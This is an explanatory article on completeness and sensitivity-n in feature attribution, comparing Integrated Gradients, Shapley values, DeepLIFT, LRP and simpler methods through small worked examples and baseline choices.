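# Completeness and Sensitivity-n in Feature Attribution, and How Completeness Is Measured

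## Attributions, baselines and removing a feature

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the entries in a patient's record, and returns an output. An attribution method assigns each of these inputs, or features, a number that represents its contribution to the output. Developers use attributions to debug models, and attributions can also help people who rely on a prediction. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied them to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, so that a specialist could see which parts of the image contributed to a grade.

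Attributions are hard to check because when a heat map highlights an odd patch of background, the attribution method may be wrong or the model may really depend on that patch, and we can't tell which from the heat map alone. Some researchers have therefore proposed arithmetic rules that attributions should obey. Completeness is the rule that all the attributions add up to the change in the model's output between a reference input and the actual input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced sensitivity-n, the rule that the attributions of any n features add up to the change in output when those features are removed. Both rules depend on how removing a feature is defined.

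### One score, many features

A classifier usually returns one score for each class, and an attribution explains only one of these scores. The attributions for "cat" and for "dog" on the same photograph are therefore two different lists. Ancona and colleagues usually use the score of the correct class, while Sundararajan and colleagues, in their image experiments, used the highest score. Below, f(x) denotes the chosen score at the input x = (x₁, …, x_N), where N is the number of features.

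The form of the score also matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines f as the raw class score, before the network converts scores to probabilities. Other methods explain the probability or its log-odds. Converting scores to probabilities is nonlinear, so contributions that add up in the raw score generally do not add up in the probability.

The analyst partly decides what counts as a feature. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, and a network that processes text represents each word as a vector. To get one attribution per pixel or word, Ancona and colleagues summed the attributions over the pixel's colour channels or the components of the word's vector. The result is the attribution vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_N). A positive φᵢ means that feature i raised the score, and a negative one that it lowered the score. Heat maps often show positive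 attributions in red and negative ones in blue.

### The baseline as a stand-in for absence

Saying that a feature contributed to an output means comparing that output with what it would have been otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people assign blame this way, by imagining the same situation with the suspected cause absent. With most models, a feature can't simply be left out, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Explaining by Removing*. A network with 10,000 input slots, for example, needs a value in every slot. One could train a separate model for every subset of the features, and a few methods do, but their explanations then depend on several models instead of the one being explained.

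The usual shortcut for removing a feature is to replace its value with the corresponding value from a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of information, and leave the other features unchanged. The baseline for images is usually a black picture, and for text it is often a vector of zeros in place of each word.

Ancona and colleagues note that an all-zero input gives a score of exactly zero for every class if the network has no additive constants and its activation functions pass through the origin. Real networks often come close to that even when they break the conditions. They still call the choice of zero as a baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary". Because the baseline has to be a possible input, a zero that means "missing" looks the same as a zero that was actually measured. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of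 a medical model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so it is a poor way to represent "not measured". If a patient's record did contain a 0, substituting the baseline would change nothing, and the feature would get no credit for a prediction of high risk. Black pixels likewise get no credit with a black baseline, even where they make up most of the animal in the picture. Zero doesn't always mean black, though. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Ancona and colleagues, the background had the value −1 and the pen stroke 1, so their zero baseline was halfway between the two.

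Removing a word from text also requires a baseline. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word "green" in "He is a green hand" with a special mask token, on the grounds that this deletes the word's meaning without adding anything artificial. How well that works depends on the model's training. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learned by filling in masked words, so its mask token had come to represent "no information at this position". Ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, have no such baseline.

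There may be no ideal baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested image baselines in *Back to the Baseline* and found none that both erased the information and kept the picture realistic, though they then constructed one with a better trade-off. Other methods average the output over many replacement values instead of using a single baseline. Ancona and colleagues define sensitivity-n with one fixed baseline, in which every feature is zero.

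### Removal effects and interactions

Let S be any group of features. Its removal effect is the drop in output when every feature in the group takes its baseline value:

D(S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S at their baseline values)

If S contains all the features, D(S) is f(x) − f(x′), the whole change between the input and the baseline. (Readers who go on to Covert and colleagues or to Sarpong and Commey should know that S there means the features that stay.)

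A function small enough to work out by hand makes the idea concrete. Take

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 4·x₂·x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0, 0). The output is 1 + 4 = 5 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Three features form seven groups.

| Group S | Input after removal | Output after removal | Removal effect D(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| {2} | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
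| {3} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| {1, 2} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| {1, 3} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| {2, 3} | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5 |

Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 1, whatever else is missing. Removing feature 2 or feature 3 alone lowers it by 4, so the removal effects of {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both 1 + 4 = 5. Removing features 2 and 3 together also lowers the output by 4, rather than the 8 that separate effects would give, because the product 4·x₂·x₃ is already zero once either factor is zero.

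This shortfall is an interaction, the part of a group's removal effect that the separate effects of its members do not account for. For the pair it is D({2, 3}) − D({2}) − D({3}) = 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) computes the same quantity from four model outputs but with the opposite sign, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. With a single baseline, Oh's quantity is f(x) minus the two outputs with one feature removed plus the output with both removed, here 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 4. It can be read as the effect of feature 2 while feature 3 is present (4) minus its effect once feature 3 is removed (0).

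Interactions can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is on and 0 if both are off, and suppose both are on. Removing just one changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. Removing both lowers the output by 1. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and someone who removed only one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Oh argues more generally that a single score per feature cannot show whether the feature acts alone or only in combination with others, so two features with similar scores may play different roles.

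A model is additive at a given input and baseline when its removal effects contain no interactions, so that D(S) is always the sum of the separate effects of the features in S. Linear models are additive everywhere, and so is any sum of one-feature functions, even nonlinear ones, such as sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). Other functions can be additive at some inputs and baselines but not others, as the running example shows. If the input changes to (1, 1, 0), the product is already zero, so only feature 1 has a removal effect and the interaction disappears. If the input stays at (1, 1, 1) but the baseline changes to (0, 1, 0), feature 2 has the same value in both, so removing it does nothing. Feature 3 alone then accounts for the 4, and the function is again additive.

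N features form 2^N − 1 groups, too many to test for an image, so researchers who compare attributions with removal effects sample some of the groups and correlate the attributions with the effects. The Pearson correlation of two paired lists of numbers measures how close the pairs are to a straight line. It ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one, and is 0 when there is no linear trend. It doesn't depend on scale or offset, so a list of numbers and the same list doubled have a correlation of 1.

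### Slopes and contributions

Two quite different quantities go by the name of attribution. One describes how the output would respond to a tiny change in a feature, and the other how much the feature, at its present value, contributes compared with the baseline. Ancona and colleagues separate them with an example about money. A linear model predicts the total capital C that two investments will produce in ten years:

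C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. This is true however much money is already in each.

Now suppose that the investor has put in x₁ = 100,000 and x₂ = 1,000 dollars. The model predicts a total of 115,000. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested, with zero as the baseline, attributes 105,000 of this total to the first investment and 10,000 to the second. (The paper misprints the second contribution as 1,000, which does not fit its own total.) The first investment now ranks higher because it produced more than nine tenths of the total, although the second is still by far the better place for the next dollar.

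The two quantities have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. The first is in units of output per unit of input, here dollars returned per dollar invested, and the second, the contribution, is in units of output. Only contributions can sensibly add up to a change in output, so completeness and sensitivity-n concern contributions.

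The terms "local" and "global" have more than one meaning in work on attribution. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) does the same, but notes that other authors use the words differently. Covert and colleagues call an explanation local if it covers one prediction and global if it covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so slopes and contributions are both local in their sense. The terms "slope" and "contribution" avoid this confusion.

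### Two simple methods

The multiplication in the investment example is already an attribution method. It is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output in that feature, measured at the input:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, the slope is the model's coefficient, and Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners regularly inspect the product of coefficient and feature value when they debug such models. Gradient × Input applies the same idea to neural networks. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute the slopes for all features. Its baseline is implicitly zero, because it extends the slope at xᵢ in a straight line down to 0.

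Occlusion-1 works by removal. It sets one feature to zero, runs the model again and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = D({i})

This method needs no access to the inside of the model, but it needs an extra run for every feature, or 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The name distinguishes it from the older practice of sliding a grey patch over the picture. When Ancona and colleagues tried several patch sizes on one image, the attributions concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches. Interactions between pixels would explain this, since hiding one pixel changes the output little while its neighbours still carry the same information.

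Gradient × Input and Occlusion-1 can disagree badly. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so Gradient × Input gives 2 · 0 = 0. Occlusion-1 resets x to 0, which lowers the output from 1 to 0, so it gives 1. The second answer better describes what x contributed. Networks also flatten out like this in practice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots an image classifier's score as the picture fades in from the baseline, and the score climbs early and then barely changes.

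On a linear model, Gradient × Input and Occlusion-1 both return the coefficient times the feature value. Ancona and colleagues prove that several more elaborate methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, do the same when the baseline is zero. They also show that Occlusion-1 equals the feature's value times the average slope of the output as that feature alone moves from zero to its present value. Gradient × Input uses the slope at the present value, so the two methods agree whenever the output is a straight line in each feature separately, even if the features interact.

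The running example is such a case. Its slopes at (1, 1, 1) are 1 for the first feature, 4·x₃ = 4 for the second and 4·x₂ = 4 for the third. Every feature has the value 1, so Gradient × Input gives (1, 4, 4). Occlusion-1 takes its values from the first three rows of the table and also gives (1, 4, 4). Both methods assign the full product to each of features 2 and 3, so the attributions add up to 9 for an output of 5.

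## Completeness, the rule that attributions sum to the output change

Completeness rules out attributions like (1, 4, 4) in the running example, whose sum overshoots the change in output. An attribution vector is complete if

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N = f(x) − f(x′)

The right-hand side is the removal effect of all the features together, so a complete method divides that effect among the features. In the running example, the effect is 5. The equation fixes only the total, so (1, 2, 2), (1, 0, 4) and (5, 0, 0) all satisfy it.

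Attributions can also sum to less than the output change. In a model that outputs 1 when either of two features is on, Occlusion-1 gives both features 0 when both are on, so the attributions sum to 0 for an output change of 1.

### Five names for nearly the same rule

The oldest version of this rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a cooperating group among its members, and game theorists call one of his axioms efficiency. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* states that if the players outside a coalition add nothing to any group, the members' shares must add up to what the coalition earns. When this is applied to a model, the features are the players, and a coalition earns the rise in output when its members take their input values and all other features stay at the baseline. The coalition of all N features then earns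 f(x) − f(x′).

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which passes the output f(x) back through the network as a quantity called relevance. Its conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to sum to f(x). The rule has no baseline, so the attributions must sum to the output itself. Bach and colleagues had in mind classifiers whose positive scores mean that an object is present and whose negative scores mean that it is absent, which makes a score of zero the natural point of comparison.

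*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presented DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between an output and its value on a reference input. Its completeness rule, summation-to-delta, requires the contributions to sum to that difference. The rule applies to any neuron in the network, including the output, and the contributions can come from any set of neurons sufficient to compute its value. An earlier DeepLIFT preprint, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), also required that the set have no redundant members, because otherwise the same change could count twice, once for a neuron and once for another neuron that depends on it.

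The name completeness comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, and their formula is the one above. The last name, local accuracy, belongs to SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on Shapley's work. They write the rule as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_N

where φ₀ is a base value. For DeepLIFT, φ₀ is the output on the reference input, and the equation is completeness with one term moved to the other side. For SHAP, φ₀ is the model's average prediction over the data. Removing a feature then means averaging over the values it might have taken.

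Suppose each feature of the running example is 0 or 1 in the data with equal probability, independently of the others. The average output is then 0.5 + 4 · 0.25 = 1.5, and the SHAP values at (1, 1, 1) are (0.5, 1.5, 1.5). They add up to 3.5, the difference between the output of 5 and the average of 1.5, whereas attributions with a zero baseline explain the difference between 5 and 0.

Adding a constant to the model further distinguishes the rules. If we add 2 to the running example, the output is 7 at the input, 2 at the zero baseline and 3.5 on average.

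| Name | Method | The attributions must add up to | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Shapley values with a fixed baseline | earnings of all features together | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Conservation | LRP | output at the input | 7 |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | output minus output on the reference input | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Completeness | Integrated Gradients | output minus output at the baseline | 7 − 2 = 5 |
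| Local accuracy | SHAP | output minus average output | 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 |

The total also depends on which score the analyst explains. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a probability computed by applying the S-shaped sigmoid function to x₁ + x₂, with both features 0 at the baseline. The probability is 0.5 at the baseline and can't exceed 1, so if both contributions are positive, they sum to at most 0.5. At (50, 0) the first feature contributes 0.5. At (100, 100) each feature contributes 0.25, so the first feature's contribution has halved although its value has doubled. They therefore recommend explaining the log-odds, here x₁ + x₂, to which the first feature contributes 50 at (50, 0) and 100 at (100, 100).

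### Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Gradient × Input measures the slope only at the input. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies this average by the distance that the feature has moved:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a picture with a black baseline, intermediate values of α give darkened copies of the picture.

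The attributions add up because of the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that integrating a function's rate of change gives its total change. Let g(α) be the output at the point α on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). When α increases slightly, all the features move at once, feature i at the speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

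Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions.

On the running example, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) passes through the points (α, α, α). The slope in feature 1 is always 1, so its attribution is 1. The slope in feature 2 is 4·x₃ = 4α, which averages 2 along the line, and feature 3 is the same by symmetry. The attributions are therefore (1, 2, 2), which sum to 5. The method also works for the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For the input x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the attribution is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change.

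Sundararajan and colleagues require the function to be continuous and to have a slope almost everywhere. Networks with ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet this condition (a ReLU is the function max(0, z)). A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 doesn't. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to x even though x caused the entire change.

The proof does not require a straight path, so a path that bends also gives complete attributions, though it may divide the total differently. In the running example, a path that raises feature 2 fully before changing feature 3 gives (1, 0, 4). Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, choose the path using knowledge of which features cause which. In gene expression data, for instance, their method can move credit from a gene to the protein that regulates it. The total stays the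 same, but a feature that the model ignores can receive credit if it influences one that the model uses.

### Shapley values: adding features one at a time

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value of a game to a player as the player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. For a model, every feature starts at its baseline value, and the features switch to their input values one at a time, in some order. A feature's credit is the change in output when it switches, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

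Three features have six orders, and in the running example they give these credits:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Every row adds up to 5 because the credits are successive differences. In the order 2, 1, 3, the output stays at 0, then rises to 1 and then to 5, so the credits are 0 − 0, 1 − 0 and 5 − 1. In the sum, the intermediate outputs cancel, leaving the last output minus the starting one, which is f(x) − f(x′) in any order. Since each order is complete, so is the average.

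An equivalent formula groups together the orders that give a feature the same predecessors. Write T for a set of features that have already switched, and v(T) for the output at that point:

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (N − |T| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over all sets T that don't contain feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. For feature 2 in the running example, only the sets that contain feature 3 add to the sum: {3}, with a weight of 1/6, and {1, 3}, with a weight of 1/3. The credit is 4 in both cases, so the attribution is 4 · (1/6 + 1/3) = 2.

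Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here but can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). Whichever feature switches last raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5). Both vectors are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. They do point to a difference in computation. A single order takes one run of the network per feature, as Occlusion-1 does, while Integrated Gradients usually needs at most a few hundred gradient computations.

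### DeepLIFT and LRP: passing the total back layer by layer

DeepLIFT and LRP both work backwards through the network. A typical neuron computes z = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b from its inputs aᵢ, weights wᵢ and a constant b called the bias, then applies an activation function such as a ReLU to z. Each method starts with a total at the output, divides it among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the features. The attributions are complete if every step preserves the total and the starting total is f(x) − f(x′).

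LRP starts with f(x) and passes the fraction wᵢaᵢ/z of a neuron's relevance to each input i. These fractions add up to 1 only if the bias is zero. If two inputs supply 3 and 2 and the bias supplies 1, then z = 6, and a neuron with a relevance of 6 passes on 3 and 2, while the remaining 1 stays with the bias. Bach and colleagues give the general formula, in which the bias absorbs a fraction b/z of each neuron's relevance, and note that this part can be redistributed among the inputs. The common variant ε-LRP also loses relevance because it adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep the fractions from becoming very large when z is close to 0.

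DeepLIFT starts with the output change f(x) − f(x′). It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each neuron differs between the two runs. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels, and the change in z equals the sum of the input changes weighted by wᵢ. For the activation function, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Each neuron therefore passes its full contribution to its inputs, so if the contributions in one layer sum to f(x) − f(x′), those in the layer below do too.

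A small network shows the difference. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which rises with x₁ + x₂ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The output is 0 at the zero baseline and 1 at the input (1, 1). Between these two points, the inner sum 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, half as much. Each feature lowers the inner sum by 1, so DeepLIFT counts it as lowering the ReLU's output by 0.5 and raising the final output by 0.5. The resulting attributions, (0.5, 0.5), sum to the output change of 1. The ReLU's output is 0 at (1, 1), so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 in front of it, and the feature attributions are (0, 0).

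Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, and so satisfies completeness, if the network has no biases and every activation function returns 0 for an input of 0. Without biases, ε-LRP distributes all of f(x) among the features, provided that ε is negligible. If the activation functions also return 0 at 0, then f(0) = 0, so f(x) equals the change from the zero baseline. The sigmoid violates the second condition because it returns 0.5 at 0. It also makes LRP unstable, because LRP uses the ratio of an activation function's output to its input, which for the sigmoid is about 50 at an input of 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids.

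They also prove that ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input when all the activation functions are ReLUs. It follows that Gradient × Input is complete in a ReLU network without biases. It overshoots in the running example because that function contains a product, which such a network doesn't have.

### A product that DeepLIFT counts twice

The Rescale rule covers activation functions that take one input. Some networks also multiply neurons by each other. An LSTM, for example, is a network that reads a text word by word and uses products as gates that decide how much of its memory to keep. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT, designed to be complete, is not complete for such products. Their example is

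h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

The output is 1 · 1 = 1 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so complete attributions add up to 1.

In the formulation of Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT uses the ratio of output change to input change at each ReLU and the ordinary slope at the product. The first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.5. The second ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The product's slope with respect to each factor is the value of the other factor, which is 1 at the input. The attributions are therefore 2 · 0.5 · 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 for x₂. Their sum is 2, twice the change in output, because the method attributes the full product to each factor.

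Integrated Gradients follows the line (2α, α). The output stays at 0 until α = 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on. From there to α = 1, the slope in x₁ is α and the slope in x₂ is 2α − 1:

φ₁ = 2 · ∫ α dα = 0.75

φ₂ = 1 · ∫ (2α − 1) dα = 0.25

with both integrals running from 0.5 to 1. The sum is 1, as completeness requires.

The failure also occurs in trained networks. In tests on several image and text classifiers, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated Integrated Gradients well, except on an LSTM that classified film reviews. They advise against using this version of DeepLIFT for such models. One repair is to use a complete rule to share the product's change between its factors too. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derive from DeepLIFT, computes Shapley values for small components of a network and chains them together. When both factors of a product rise from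 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Passing these values back through the two ReLUs gives (0.5, 0.5), which again adds up to 1.

### The leftover from approximating the integral

In practice, software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients for large networks with the average slope at m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues place these points at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. On the running example, the attributions of features 2 and 3 are then 2 + 2/m each, and the total is 5 + 4/m. With one step, the only point is the input itself, so the method is the same as Gradient × Input and the total is 9. The total falls to 5.4 with ten steps, 5.2 with twenty and 5.04 with a hundred.

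The placement of the points also matters. The slopes in this example grow steadily along the line, so a single point at α = 0.5 gives exactly (1, 2, 2). Real networks are less regular. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error below 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′) and to add steps if the two differ too much. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, can return this difference, which it calls the "convergence delta", along with the attributions.

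A large leftover means something is wrong with the calculation. Usually there are too few steps, and adding more shrinks the leftover. If it doesn't shrink, the output may jump somewhere along the line, or the code may compute the slopes incorrectly. DeepLIFT doesn't use an integral, so a leftover there suggests an operation that its rules don't cover, like the product above.

A small leftover is weaker evidence, since errors in different features can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the exact attributions are (1, −1). One step gives (2, −2), which doubles both attributions, but the leftover is still 0 because both vectors sum to 0. A leftover of 0 also doesn't show that the total is divided correctly among the features. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides f(x) in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. Applied to 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), it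 gives (1.5, 0.5), which has the correct sum but assigns x₂ a positive attribution even though x₂ lowered the output by 1.

How useful the check is depends on the method. Expected gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, averages over many baselines and, as Michiels and colleagues describe, draws a random baseline and a random α together. A single draw is usually far from complete. With a zero baseline in the running example, the total should be 5, but α = 0.9 gives 8.2 and α = 0.1 gives 1.8, so the method's leftover partly measures sampling error. For Shapley values estimated from a few complete orders, the leftover is always 0, even after one order that gives (1, 0, 4) instead of (1, 2, 2). Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by linear regression, constrains the fit to the correct total, so its leftover is 0 however few groups of features it has tried.

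## Arguments for and against requiring completeness

People who require completeness argue that a complete explanation assigns all of the change in output, and that its attributions are amounts of output that a reader can add up over pixels or words. They also point out that completeness, together with a few other axioms, singles out one method. Getting the total right is not much of an achievement in itself, because a method such as Kernel SHAP builds the correct total into its calculation.

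### Leaving nothing unassigned

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". Only the features change between the baseline and the input, so their contributions should add up to the change in output. If they add up to less, the explanation has left out something that mattered. Occlusion-1, for example, falls short when either of two features is enough to keep the output at 1.

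Sundararajan and colleagues also derive a weaker axiom from completeness. If the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They reason that the whole output change must be attributed to the one feature that changed. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this does not follow from completeness alone. For example, if only x₁ changed and the output rose by 1, the attributions (0, 1) are complete, yet they give all the credit to x₂, which did not change. Integrated Gradients avoids this because its formula multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0 for an unchanged feature.

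More generally, completeness is one equation in N unknowns, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. In the running example, the equation allows not only (5, 0, 0) but also the flat vector (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), which doesn't distinguish between the features at all. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, add that anyone can make an existing map complete afterwards. If the attributions have a non-zero sum, it is enough to multiply each of them by

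(f(x) − f(x′)) / (φ₁ + … + φ_N)

This rescaling can make a map worse. Gradient × Input gives (1, 4, 4) in the running example, and the factor is 5/9, so the rescaled attributions are about (0.56, 2.22, 2.22). Feature 1 doesn't interact with the others, and its attribution of 1 was correct before the rescaling. If a map sums to −1 when the output rose by 1, the factor is −1, and rescaling reverses the sign of every attribution.

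Weiss Haddad and colleagues conclude that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The rescaling argument supports the claim that it isn't sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, they point to well-regarded methods that violate completeness but do well on evaluation metrics. This evidence is weaker, because many such metrics delete pixels in order of attribution and record how the output falls. Multiplying all attributions by 7 wouldn't change that order, so a wrong scale wouldn't affect the score.

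Defenders of Integrated Gradients and SHAP can answer that completeness was never proposed on its own, and that rescaled and flat maps break other axioms these methods satisfy. Rescaled Gradient × Input breaks linearity, which requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the attributions for each. In the running example, x₁ + 4·x₂·x₃, it gives (1, 0, 0) for x₁ and (0, 2, 2) for the product, which add up to (1, 2, 2), but it gives (0.56, 2.22, 2.22) for the whole function. The flat map breaks the dummy axiom, which requires an attribution of 0 for any feature that the model ignores. For the model x₁ alone, it gives 1/3 to each of the two ignored features. The rescaling objection therefore shows that completeness is inadequate as a stand-alone test, but it doesn't apply to methods that satisfy all the axioms.

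### Large attributions that cancel

Adding 100 to one attribution and subtracting 100 from another leaves the sum unchanged, so (1, 102, −98) is also complete in the running example. But large opposite attributions are sometimes correct. For 100·x₁ − 99·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the features contribute 100 and −99, and a reader should know that the output of 1 is a small difference between large effects.

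Integrated Gradients can also produce such pairs when no large effects exist. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.01 · sin(1000·(x₁ − x₂))

at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The output never leaves the range from −0.01 to 0.01. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so the sine stays at 0, where it is steepest. The slope in x₁ is 10 along the entire line and the slope in x₂ is −10. The attributions are (10, −10), although no change to the features could move the output by more than 0.02. Their sum is 0, which is exactly the output change, so the completeness check passes.

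A trained network is unlikely to look like this sine, but Lundstrom and colleagues report that researchers generally blame the noise in Integrated Gradients maps on sharp fluctuations in the slope. One common remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting maps. In the sine example, this would remove most of the spurious 10 and −10. However, the averaged attributions sum to the average output of the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline, so they are no longer exactly complete for the original input.

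### Attributions in the units of the output

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) argues that completeness also gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. An attribution of 3 stands for 3 units of the output change. Without a fixed total, a method could double all its attributions and there would be no way to tell which version was right.

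Completeness matters most when people use the model's score as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit information. Suppose the premium is $620 for an applicant and $500 for the baseline applicant. Complete attributions must add up to the $120 difference, and might assign $150 to a past default, $20 to a short credit history and −$50 to a low loan balance. Completeness is less useful for a classifier whose users only look at the top label, because they don't need to know how much of the score for "cat" came from the ears.

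The units also determine how to combine attributions. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain risk predictions from a model that receives many features per signal. To get one number per signal, the researchers summed its features' attributions instead of averaging them, because averages would no longer satisfy efficiency and would be on a different scale from the other variables' attributions. Suppose a signal has 100 features that together raise the log-odds of a complication by 0.3. Their average is 0.003, which would make the signal look negligible next to a single variable that contributes 0.1.

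One objection is that the amounts depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives these results for the running example at (1, 1, 1):

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Output change | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5 | (1, 2, 2) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 5 | (1, 0, 4) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 | (0, 0, 4) |

All three vectors are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself and a reader can ignore the baseline. They also say that a near-zero output isn't enough to make a baseline good, and the table gives an example. The baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have an output of 0, but feature 2 gets an attribution of 2 with one and 0 with the other.

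The better reply is that each of the table's three rows correctly answers a different question, set by its baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and ask researchers to report the baseline along with the heat map. The units argument still holds, but a share of $150 is useful to an applicant only if they know which other applicant the model was comparing them with.

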